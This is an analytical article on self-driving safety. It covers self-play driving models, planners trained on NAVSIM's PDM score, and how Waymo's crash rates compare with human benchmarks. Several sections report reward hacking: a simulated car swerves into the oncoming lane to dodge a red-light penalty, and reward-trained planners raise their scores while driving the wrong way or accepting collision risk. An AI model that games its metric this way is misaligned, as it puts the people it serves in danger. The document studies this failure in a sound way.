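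In a separate test, the model drove more than 3 million km between incidents. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. That figure counts crashes instead of crashed vehicles, the mistake that Scanlon and colleagues found in earlier benchmarks. Each crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so the average driver covers only about 470,000 km per police-reported crash. The simulated incidents may also include contacts too minor for anyone to report.

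Both points make the model look worse than it should, but the test was much easier than real driving in other ways. All the other road users were copies of the same model, with their rewards set to put safety first. The model also received the positions and speeds of nearby traffic without having to interpret camera images. The 3 million km is evidence that these cars rarely hit each other, but it is little evidence of how often they would hit people.

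### What self-play leaves out

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it in a real car. On one set of simulated routes, their two models had driving scores of 29 and 30, while Gigaflow's had 93. They used much smaller networks, a different map and far less simulated driving, so the gap doesn't show that Gigaflow's results were wrong. But when they watched recordings of the failures, they traced many to the reward.

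The reward function deducted points for crossing a stop line while the light was red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations inspected, the car moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and avoided the penalty. Most of the other violations were recorded because the test, unlike the reward function, also penalised cars that had crossed the line before the light turned red.

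The reward had no term for stopping at stop signs, because the map didn't distinguish them from yield signs. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 117 stop-sign violations. In 62 percent, the car didn't need to yield; in 24 percent, it yielded but stopped in the wrong place; and in 14 percent, it created a dangerous situation. The collision penalty had mostly taught the car to yield, but it hadn't learned to stop when the road was clear.

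More training may not make a self-play model safe around unfamiliar drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested models both among copies of themselves and among vehicles that follow a standard formula for keeping their distance. The models' at-fault collision rates differed between the two kinds of traffic, and extending training to 100 billion steps did not close the gap. The paper suggests random reward weights like Gigaflow's as a remedy, because they expose the model to a wider range of behaviour.

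Human road users also follow conventions that a simulation may not contain. For instance, identical cars could learn to pass each other on the wrong side of a narrow road, which would fail when one of them met a human driver. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a small amount of imitation to a simple reward for reaching the destination safely. The model was trained in 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor, using only 30 minutes of human driving, 2,500 times less than comparable imitation methods. The paper reports that the model coordinates with recorded human drivers it had not seen in training.

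*TerraZero* (2026) points out that using an imitation loss to keep a model close to human driving also ties it to the recordings, when self-play could otherwise explore beyond them. *SHRED* (2026) still uses no human data but makes the simulated traffic more varied. In Gigaflow, pedestrians follow the same equations of motion as cars, whereas *SHRED* gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians each a separate way of moving and separate rewards.

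Gigaflow also left out most of perception. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to models that drive from images. It reports that what these models learn in simulation carries over to real-world observations after a fairly small adjustment to the perception system, and that their driving keeps improving with more simulated experience. The evidence comes from simulation and benchmarks, so it gives no crash rate to compare with Waymo's.

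## What happens when planners are trained on the score that grades them?

A planner is the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path for the next few seconds. Researchers compare planners on shared benchmarks. Each benchmark has a fixed set of driving scenes and a formula for scoring the planner. Many teams now also train their planners to score well on that formula. These planners usually score higher, but some drive worse in ways the formula doesn't measure.

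### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Tests of planners, like training, can be open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop test scores each plan against a recording. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the plan, and the planner then makes another from the car's new position. Open-loop tests are quick and repeatable, while closed-loop tests can take hours per planner and their results vary from run to run.

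The traditional open-loop score is the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one, much like the loss in behaviour cloning. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) showed that a planner could match the best results on nuScenes, a popular collection of recorded drives, using only data on the car's own motion. A car doing 10 m/s on a clear, straight road will usually be about 30 metres farther along in three seconds, so a planner can usually predict the recorded path there from speed and direction alone. It could therefore score well on distance without detecting pedestrians.

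Closed-loop tests ranked planners very differently. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving, *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found that a rule-based method more than twenty years old beat every leading learned planner. nuPlan's own paper, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), reports a similar result but warns that the winning planner may have had an unfair advantage because the simulated traffic followed much the same rules. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) cites another test in which planners with strong open-loop results collided when the scenario became interactive.

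### How the PDM score works

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that falls between the two kinds of test. The planner receives real sensor data and proposes a single four-second path. A simulated controller then steers the car along that path while other road users repeat their recorded movements. *BLUE* (2026) notes that this setup cannot model long interactions or errors that build up over several plans.

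NAVSIM scores the simulated drive with the Predictive Driver Model (PDM) score:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a stationary object, and 0 if it causes any other collision. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area. TTC is 1 if the time to collision never gets too short, and C is 1 if acceleration and turning stay within comfort limits. EP, for progress, ranges from 0 to 1, depending on how far the car gets along its route compared with a reference planner. Papers usually multiply the average by 100.

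Three invented plans show how the formula works:

| Plan | Collision and road checks | TTC | Comfort | Progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely but slowly | Pass | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | (5 + 2 + 4)/12 = 0.92 |
| Gets too close to another car | Pass | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0 + 2 + 5)/12 = 0.58 |
| Hits another car | Fail | Any | Any | Any | 0 |

A planner trained to raise its average score can gain by risking collisions, even though a collision reduces the score to zero. Suppose it can raise its progress from 0.8 to 0.9 by driving faster, and it passes every other check unless it crashes. Its score rises from 0.917 to 0.958 when it doesn't crash, so driving faster raises the average score as long as it crashes in less than about 4.3 percent of four-second runs. No passenger would accept that much risk for slightly faster progress.

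The TTC check is also a problem because it is pass-or-fail. If the limit were 1 second, a plan whose TTC never fell below 4 seconds would get the same mark as one whose TTC fell to 1.1 seconds. Plans whose TTC fell to 0.9 and 0.1 seconds would both fail, although the second is far more dangerous. Progress earns credit for every extra metre, so a planner can raise its score by letting its TTC drop to just above the limit when that lets it travel farther.

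*FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a planner to generate paths for a requested score. High-scoring paths often lay close to the pass-or-fail limits, and requesting a higher score initially made the planner too aggressive and lowered its overall performance. The paper addressed this partly by replacing the single time-to-collision (TTC) mark in training with the predicted collision time at each moment of the plan, so that training reflects how close the plan is to failing.

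### The human filter in the extended score

NAVSIM's second version uses an extended PDM score. It adds two checks that multiply the whole score, one for driving in the right direction and one for obeying traffic lights. The weighted average now also includes lane keeping, comfort when the plan continues from the car's recorded motion, and consistency between successive plans.

It also adds a human filter, which *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) gives as a formula. If the recorded human driver scored 0 on a check, the planner gets 1 on that check whatever it did; otherwise, the planner keeps its own score. According to *WA-JEPA* (2026), the filter covers every part of the score except consistency between plans.

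The filter is meant to avoid penalising a planner for reasonable behaviour. If a human crosses into the oncoming lane to pass a parked lorry, penalising a planner for doing the same would teach it to wait behind the lorry forever. If the road is blocked and the human makes no progress, the planner should not lose points for waiting either.

But the filter doesn't check whether the human had a good reason for breaking the rule. If the recorded driver ran a red light, a planner can run it too without losing points. The filter also ignores how badly the planner broke the rule, so it excuses worse violations than the driver's. The metric therefore uses whoever was driving during the recording as its human standard, rather than an average driver or a careful and competent one.

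The filter's implementation can also change which planner scores higher. NAVSIM's maintainers corrected the filter, and *VAULT* (Xing, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reports results from both versions. The paper's own planner rose from 88.3 to 91.2 with no change in its driving. In results collected from other papers, DiffusionDriveV2 scores 85.5 to the original DiffusionDrive's 84.7 under the old version, but 87.5 to the original's 88.2 under the corrected one.

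The extended score can also include a second stage, which puts the planner in artificial scenes that start from slightly different positions. The human filter does not apply in these scenes. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that the first-stage score is multiplied by a weighted average of the second-stage scores. A planner therefore has to do well in both stages.

### Training on perfect scores

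Xing and colleagues trained their planner, VAULT, directly on NAVSIM's official scoring program. During training, VAULT proposes many paths for each scene, and the program scores them. Paths with a perfect score go into a pool, and VAULT learns to imitate them as well as the human driver's path. A perfect score requires full marks for progress, so the pool can contain paths that go farther than the human did. In some scenes, the human stayed behind a slower car, while a path in the pool overtook it. The overtaken car repeats its recorded movements and can't react, so the score doesn't account for any braking or swerving the manoeuvre might have caused.

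VAULT averaged 94.6 on the PDM score, against 94.8 for the recorded humans. The totals are almost equal, but the components differ:

| | VAULT | Recorded humans |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 99.0 | 100 |
| Stayed on drivable area | 98.8 | 100 |
| Time to collision | 96.4 | 100 |
| Comfort | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| Progress | 92.9 | 87.5 |
| PDM score | 94.6 | 94.8 |

VAULT's average collision score of 99.0 means that it caused a collision in 1 to 2 percent of the scenes, depending on how many involved stationary objects. The humans caused none. VAULT still scored nearly as high because its extra progress added 5.4 × 5/12 = 2.25 points. That is an improvement only if a little extra distance is worth those collisions, and few people would say it is.

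VAULT can't run the official program on the road, because the program needs data on what other road users do next. Instead, it uses a second network to estimate the score of each proposed path and picks the path with the highest estimate. *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which reached 94.5 with a similar design, warns that maximising an estimated score can exploit the estimator's errors. It limits this by keeping each new version of its path generator close to the previous one.

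### What reward training changed

In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether planners drive better after training on the score. They compared published versions of the same planners before and after reinforcement learning. The earlier versions had learned by imitation, and the later ones had also trained with rewards based wholly or partly on the PDM score or its components.

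The table gives results for about 12,000 NAVSIM test scenes. Outside junctions, the lane-keeping check fails if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for about two seconds. Heading jitter measures how much the planned direction wobbles.

| Planner | PDM score | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller model | 86.3 → 90.5 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
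| ReCogDrive, larger model | 86.9 → 90.3 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

All five planners' scores rose. In four of them, lane keeping got worse and heading jitter increased, though only slightly in Qwen-Drive. NoRD improved on both measures, so reward training does not always worsen behavior that the score leaves out.

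Worse lane keeping isn't always worse driving, but driving on the wrong side of the road is harder to justify. NAVSIM measures whether a planner drives in the correct direction, but the original PDM score gives this measure no weight. Both ReCogDrive models got slightly worse on it as their scores rose.

Zhu and colleagues confirmed this blind spot with 42 pairs of paths. In each pair, one path followed the route correctly and the other ran alongside it at the same speed, but in a lane for oncoming traffic. The wrong-way paths covered an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, yet the average scores of the two groups differed by only 0.002 points out of 100. Multiplying the score by the direction mark lowered the wrong-way paths' scores by about 80 points.

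The plans wobble for a different reason, which is that NAVSIM's score barely rewards smooth planning. NAVSIM scores the path that the simulated car follows, and the car's controller smooths out much of the planned motion. After reward training, the peak acceleration in the smaller ReCogDrive model's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². Smoothing DiffusionDrive's plans removed at least 70 percent of the jitter but changed the average score by less than 1 point.

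The comfort check could in principle catch rough driving, but the cars failed it in only 0.14 percent of evaluations. Zhu and colleagues replaced it with continuous measures of comfort, and the reward-trained DiffusionDrive kept most of its advantage. The new measures still applied to the motion after the controller had smoothed it.

### Did the gains survive harder tests?

Zhu and colleagues ran four of the planners through NAVSIM's two-stage test. They then tried a closed-loop simulation of 288 scenes, chosen because an earlier planner had done badly in similar ones. There the planners made a new plan every half-second for four seconds. Zhu and colleagues ran the simulation once with the usual controller and once with "playback", which puts the car exactly where the plan says it should be. This table gives the change in points after reward training:

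| Planner | Standard test | Two-stage test | Closed loop, controller | Closed loop, playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | +4.2 | −0.8 | +21.8 | −23.6 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | +3.5 | −0.8 | +15.8 | −20.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | +2.6 | +0.3 | +13.6 | −38.8 |
| NoRD | +10.8 | +7.9 | +18.6 | +15.6 |

On the two-stage test, which uses the extended score, the score changes for ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive are too small to distinguish from zero. These planners still became better at staying on the road and making progress, but their successive plans became much less consistent. In the first stage, the smaller ReCogDrive model's consistency mark fell from 76 to 33. Based only on the mark's weight, that drop could lower the score by about 5 points.

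Reward training had larger effects in closed-loop tests. It reduced the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27 with the controller, but raised it from 26 to 111 with playback.

Qwen-Drive's successive plans suggest how this happened. Most of its plans had the car slowing down after the first half-second. But when that time came, the next plan usually set a higher speed than the previous plan had. These upward revisions averaged 2.17 m/s with playback and 0.58 m/s with the controller. In one scene from an earlier playback run, the car went from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road. An open-loop test would miss this pattern because it scores only one plan.

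Playback is unrealistic because no real car can follow a plan exactly. The results with a controller are probably a better guide to how these planners would drive on the road, and they favour reward training. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a controller compensating for a planner's small flaws is not a problem in itself. But the reversal means that a team could train a planner successfully with one controller and get much worse driving after changing how the car carries out its plans.

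Zhu and colleagues did not establish why NoRD did better. NoRD chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which may prevent strange plans, but it also started with the lowest score and so had the most room to improve. In their tests, reward training also mostly helped Plan-R1, a planner tested on nuPlan. In 15-second closed-loop drives among simulated cars that react, the training raised Plan-R1's score from 81.0 to 87.7 and made its plans steadier, but it also made the car's movements jerkier.

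Adding a neglected behaviour to the score can help. TOAD, another planner in the study, searches for the path with the highest predicted score. Under the original PDM score, its top-scoring paths went the wrong way more often as the search went on. Under the extended score, which penalises driving in the wrong direction, its chosen paths improved slightly in this respect. The two versions of TOAD differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

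### Does the PDM score predict closed-loop driving?

A score can have blind spots and still rank planners in roughly the right order. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for planners with published results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator with traffic that reacts. Of the 15 planners they collected, eight had complete results on both benchmarks.

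The two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Distance to the recorded path did much worse. Among seven planners, Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 between distance error and the closed-loop score, but the figures in their table give about −0.14. A useful error measure should have a strong negative correlation, but with so few planners, neither value is reliably different from zero.

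They also checked each part of the PDM score separately:

| NAVSIM measure | Rank correlation with Bench2Drive score |
|---|---|
| Full PDM score | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying on drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 |

Progress was the best single predictor and collision avoidance the worst. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, which leaves little variation to compare, so the result doesn't show that collisions matter less. Comfort varied even less, and Wang and colleagues found that multiplying only the collision, drivable-area and progress scores gave the same correlation as the full score.

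Bench2Drive's own formula also favours progress. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route scores 50, the same as a car that stops halfway without hurting anyone, so a metric can predict this score well without predicting safety well.

The two rankings differed most on SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues think it drove too cautiously and lost points for being slow. There are two reasons to doubt this. They say the Bench2Drive scoring rules they used report slow driving separately from the main score. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two planners that overtook it on Bench2Drive. It beat both on all four of the NAVSIM measures that varied, so no change to the weights could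 put the three in their Bench2Drive order, and NAVSIM did not measure whatever held SafeDrive back in closed loop.

Eight planners is also a very small sample. If they had been chosen at random, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.90 would be roughly 0.55 to 0.98. The intervals for progress and collision avoidance overlap so much that their order in the table could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues add that the same planner's Bench2Drive score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

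### From research planners to robotaxis

Neither study includes a commercial robotaxi system, and research benchmarks are far too small to measure the crash rates that matter for such a system. NAVSIM's main test has about 12,000 scenes of four seconds each. That is at most 13.5 hours of driving, or about 340 miles at 25 mph. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the chance of an injury crash over that distance is about 1 in 4,400.

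The collision rates on the benchmark don't carry over to the road either. A car that caused a collision in 1 percent of four-second periods would crash about every seven minutes of driving. NAVSIM selects its scenes, and some of its collisions happen only because the other vehicles can't react. Xing and colleagues say that benchmark scores do not establish safe behaviour in real traffic.

The studies are better evidence about how training on a score can go wrong than about how often it does. Any company that trains on a score could have the same problem if the score omits something important. Companies may catch it, because they can run much larger closed-loop simulations and test on roads before release. Waymo's twelve release criteria, for example, include obedience to traffic law. Outsiders can't tell how often such checks find planners that have learned to exploit a score, because companies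 don't publish those results.

Companies may also be able to rely more on open-loop tests when they compare versions of one planner. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular mathematical relationship as the team added data and computing power to one family of models. The relationship did not hold across different designs. Zhu and colleagues also compared versions of the same planners, but for three of the four planners in their closed-loop table, whether a higher open-loop score meant better closed-loop driving depended on the controller. The training objective also changed between those versions, so a relationship that holds while a company adds data may not hold once it starts training on the score.

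## Do systems judged against human crash rates settle at human level?

The claim that human crash rates hold automated driving at about human level needs four premises:

1. Developers work towards whatever other people judge them on.
2. A pass mark at the human crash rate gives developers no credit for doing better.
3. Driving models trained on recordings of people inherit the limits of human driving.
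4. Once a system is well below the human rate, its crashes are too rare for anyone to measure further gains.

If all four premises held for Waymo, its cars should crash about as often as people do. Over 271.3 million rider-only miles to June 2026, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent below the benchmark of 3.77. So at least one premise fails for Waymo. It matters which one, because the others could still limit how safe another company's cars become.

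### What developers answer for

Developers pay attention to the human comparison. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that everyone agrees self-driving cars have to perform better than a human driver. This slightly overstates the agreement, since Streetsblog USA (2026), a street-safety news site, called that bar "way too low" in its headline on the IIHS study.

But developers are also held responsible for single crashes, whatever their average crash rate. Teoh and colleagues cite two that were enough to damage public confidence and shut down whole programmes. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

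Fear of such a crash gives a company a reason to keep improving after its crash rate falls below the human rate, and that reason gets stronger as the fleet grows. At Waymo's recent pace of about 17 million miles a month, cars that crashed at the human rate would have about two injury crashes a day. Waymo's cars have about one every three days. If the fleet grew tenfold and its crash rate stayed the same, Waymo would have nearly four a day, and each could bring a lawsuit, an investigation or bad publicity. To keep the number of crashes steady, Waymo would have to cut its rate by 90 percent.

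The premise about incentives is therefore plausible, but it doesn't imply that systems will settle at the human rate in particular. Developers have several goals, and some get harder to meet with each car they add.

### A pass mark and a ratio

People use the human crash rate both as a pass mark and as a baseline for comparison, and the two uses are easy to confuse. A system passes if its crash rate is below the human rate, no matter how far below. With a baseline, the ratio of the system's rate to the human rate keeps falling as the system improves, so a company can keep advertising the improvement.

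This invented system starts at Waymo's human benchmark and halves its injury crash rate three times:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Pass mark | Below the human rate | "Times safer" | Crashes avoided by the latest halving, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77 | Borderline | 0% | 1 | |
| 1.89 | Pass | 50% | 2 | 189 |
| 0.94 | Pass | 75% | 4 | 94 |
| 0.47 | Pass | 88% | 8 | 47 |

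The last two halvings don't change the pass/fail result. They raise the percentage, though by less each time, while the "times safer" figure doubles with every halving.

Waymo uses the ratio in its claim, quoted by Axios, to be "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". Its figures for all injury crashes give 3.77/0.67, or 5.6 times. The claim holds for pedestrian injuries (about 13 times) and for serious injuries (about 19 times, though that is based on roughly three crashes). A ratio with no lower limit thus encourages a company to improve, but also to quote the outcome with the most favorable ratio.

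The best argument for easing off at some point is in the last column, where each halving prevents fewer injuries than the one before. Each halving may well cost more, too, and a company or a city could reasonably decide that the next million dollars would do more good on street lighting. But that stopping point depends on the cost of preventing a crash, and there is no reason for it to match the human crash rate.

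A pass mark near the human crash rate makes more sense for deciding when to first release a system. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study that compared releasing systems only slightly safer than people with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that releasing early could prevent more harm. This finding is about the first release and is not a reason to stop improving the systems afterwards.

### Waymo's record by city

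Independent evidence also shows that Waymo's crash rate is far below the human rate. Teoh and colleagues found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes and 81 percent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent higher than the human rate, based on two crashes.

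Weighting each year's human rate by Waymo's own mileage noticeably changed the San Francisco figure. Applying the same weighting to every city and year gives an overall figure of 69 percent, so the way Teoh and colleagues pooled their data hardly affects the total.

Waymo's crash figures for individual cities provide another test. If judging automated systems against human drivers brought their crash rates closer to human ones, Waymo's cars should crash more often in cities where human drivers crash more often.

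| Area | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

The human crash rate more than triples from the top of the table to the bottom, but Waymo's rate shows no clear trend. Waymo's cars crash slightly less often in San Francisco than in Los Angeles, although the human rate is 2.7 times as high in San Francisco. Five cities are a small sample, and the Atlanta figure comes from only about seven crashes. Still, Waymo's rate seems to depend on its system and the traffic around it rather than settle at a fixed distance below the local human rate.

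### Is 82 percent a plateau?

A different version of the claim would be that Waymo has levelled off, only far below the human rate. The reduction in injury crashes has hardly moved while the mileage has grown 38-fold:

| Rider-only miles covered | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 85% |
| 127 million | 80% |
| 220 million | 82% |
| 271.3 million | 82% |

The earliest figure comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023). Fortune (2026) reported the 80 percent figure, and in June Waymo (2026) published the figure for 220 million miles.

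At 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate was 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against a benchmark of 2.80. That rate is based on only three crashes, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the 85 percent reduction is wide, from roughly 56 to 97 percent. The rate has since risen to 0.67, but the early figure is too uncertain to show whether the cars have since become safer or less safe.

The benchmark has also changed. Waymo now does more of its driving in San Francisco, has added Austin and Atlanta, and weights the human crash rate by where its cars drive in each city. Applying the 2023 study's human rates to today's mileage in the three original cities gives a benchmark of 3.30 and a reduction of about 79 percent. The newer method is better, but it increases Waymo's estimated reduction by a few percentage points.

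Each edition also includes all the miles in the one before, which makes recent changes hard to see. The changes are easiest to measure in airbag crashes, because Waymo gives an exact count for an earlier date. At 71.1 million miles, there had been 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, or 0.48 per million miles. By 271.3 million miles, there had been about 80. The 200 million miles in between had about 46, or 0.23 per million, which is about half the earlier rate. The human benchmark stayed at about 1.6 per million.

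The drop in the crash rate is unlikely to be due to chance. If the rate had been constant, about 21 of the 80 crashes should have happened in the first 71.1 million miles, but 34 did, more than three standard deviations above that. A change in the mix of cities or in how Waymo classifies crashes could explain some of the drop, but probably not a halving, since Waymo's airbag rates in the five cities are all between 0.23 and 0.32.

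The same subtraction works less well for injury crashes, because only rounded percentages are available for the earlier dates. If the benchmark per mile stayed constant, a reduction of 80 percent over the first 127 million miles and 82 percent over all 271.3 million would imply a reduction of about 84 percent on the newer miles. The injury crash rate has therefore probably fallen a little, and the airbag crash rate much more.

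Teoh and colleagues compare their 68 percent with two earlier results, 64 percent for Google's cars in 2017 and 55 percent for Waymo at 7.1 million miles. They conclude that Waymo is maintaining its level of safety as its technology develops and operating conditions expand. A steady percentage means more if the driving has become harder, but neither Waymo's main comparison nor the IIHS study includes freeways, and none of Waymo's current cities gets much snow.

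### The crashes that remain

The types of crash that Waymo still has help explain why the injury figure moves so slowly. These are the main types of injury crash over the 271.3 million miles:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
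| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Side-to-side between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following from an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes are about a sixth of the human total but nearly half of Waymo's. Without them, Waymo's reduction would be 89 percent.

Teoh and colleagues split front-to-rear crashes between two vehicles by which vehicle was in front. Waymo's driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle twice and were rear-ended 13 times. Human drivers have the same rate in both roles, because every such crash has one driver in each. Waymo's rate of rear-ending others was 91 percent below that of human drivers, but its rate of being rear-ended was only 40 percent below. The 95 percent confidence interval for the second figure runs from 65 percent lower to 3 percent higher, so Waymo's cars may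 not actually be rear-ended less often than human drivers.

Waymo's injury data suggests the same thing. Human drivers would be expected to have 169 front-to-rear crashes, and to be hit from behind in half of them, or about 85. Waymo's cars had 88 front-to-rear crashes. If those divide in the same proportion as the IIHS crashes, other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo in about 76 of them. This estimate is rough because the two datasets use different thresholds and some crashes involve more than two vehicles. But it suggests that people get hurt in collisions with the back of a Waymo nearly as often as with the back of an ordinary car.

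The airbag figures fit this too. Compared with human-driven cars, Waymos have 95 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag deploys in the Waymo itself, and 82 percent fewer in which one deploys in any vehicle. So in most of Waymo's remaining airbag crashes, airbags deployed only in another vehicle, as one would expect if the front of the other car hit the Waymo.

Most of the remaining crashes may therefore be due to other people's mistakes. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's driverless cars were, or might have been, the main contributor in 10 of their 64 police-reportable crashes. The Waymo was stationary in 28 of the 64. If Waymo had avoided only those 10, its crash-rate reduction would have risen from 68 to just 73 percent. On this view, the lower limit on Waymo's crash rate comes mostly from sharing the road with human drivers rather than from any benchmark, and it should drop as those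 drivers become fewer or get better automatic braking.

The floor isn't completely fixed, though. A car that brakes abruptly for a plastic bag makes a rear-end crash more likely, even if the law blames the driver behind. Across all companies, Teoh and colleagues thought the automated car was at least possibly the main contributor in seven of 53 front-to-rear crashes, but it was the striking car in only three. So in at least four of the seven, the automated car was the one that was hit. They relied on the companies' partly redacted descriptions, so they could easily have missed other such cases.

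### Do the models inherit human limits?

Imitation learning rewards a system only for matching the recorded driver, so if that driver followed too closely, keeping a safer gap counts as an error. To that extent, the premise that human performance limits the system is right.

Human drivers crash largely because of lapses, and a model trained on recordings of their driving is unlikely to learn those lapses. A driver who looks at a phone for three seconds usually doesn't crash, so the recording shows three seconds of normal driving, and the model learns the normal driving but not the distraction. The model also doesn't get drunk or tired. Waymo says its cars follow the speed limit by design, which removes another common cause of fatal crashes.

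Waymo's cars have a very different mix of crashes from human drivers. Single-vehicle and junction crashes, which a driver can often prevent by paying attention, have nearly disappeared, while front-to-rear crashes have only halved. If the cars had inherited human limits, they should have fewer crashes but in roughly the same mix. This comparison can't isolate the effect of training, because the cars also have sensors that cover every direction and separate software that can block a bad plan. But it does show that a complete system can exceed the limits of human driving even if parts of it learned from people.

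Developers can also add rewards to imitation, or train without human recordings, as the self-play experiments did. The premise describes training by imitation alone, so it could still hold for a company that used only that method.

### When do gains become too rare to measure?

The safer a system gets, the longer it takes to show that a new version is better than the old one. Suppose that two versions drive the same distance and the new one has a crash rate lower by a fraction *d*. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the old version needs to have had about

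7.84 × (2 − *d*)/*d*²

crashes. For an improvement of 20 percent, that is about 350.

A fleet at the human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles would have 350 such crashes in about 94 million miles. At Waymo's lower rate, each version would have to drive more than 520 million miles to have that many, which would take about two and a half years at the recent pace. No version is likely to stay on the road that long without changes. In general, a system that crashes 5.6 times less often needs 5.6 times as many miles to show the same percentage improvement.

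Large improvements are much easier to detect. Showing that a new version has halved the crash rate requires only about 47 crashes from the old version. Waymo's fleet would have that many injury crashes in about 70 million miles, which it drives in four months. The fall in airbag crashes was this large, and it was clear even though the fleet's rate was already well below the human rate.

Serious injuries are another matter. At its current rate, Waymo would need over 4 billion miles per version to confirm a halving.

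The premise is therefore true of small gains and of the worst crashes. For these, a company has to rely on simulation and near misses, despite their weaknesses. But it can still make a gain that it can't yet prove. It loses the publicity, which may weaken its incentive to try, but the fear of a crash that ends the programme is still a reason to improve.

### Tesla, Zoox and the missing miles

Comparing several companies would best test the general claim, but in July 2026 Waymo was still the only one that voluntarily reported its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The others have only crash counts. Teoh and colleagues found 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, between 2021 and 2024. Without mileage, we can't tell whether Zoox had fewer crashes because it was safer or because it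 drove less.

California is a partial exception, because its Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies with testing permits to report their mileage every year. Together, these companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. But the reports cover only testing in one state, much of it with a safety driver aboard. The federal crash reports cover only American roads, so they leave out Baidu's main robotaxi service, which is in China.

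Tesla recently began publishing mileage. Its robotaxi service started in Austin in June 2025 with human safety monitors in the cars, and it reported 14 crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The electric-vehicle site Electrek estimated from these figures that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as Tesla says people do. But Fortune (2026) reports that the count included a car backing into a pole or tree at 1 mph. Few people would report such a crash, so the estimate can't be compared with Waymo's injury rate or with most human benchmarks.

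In July 2026, Tesla announced 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if "notable" includes every injury crash, an average human driver would have about a one-in-three chance of driving that far without one.

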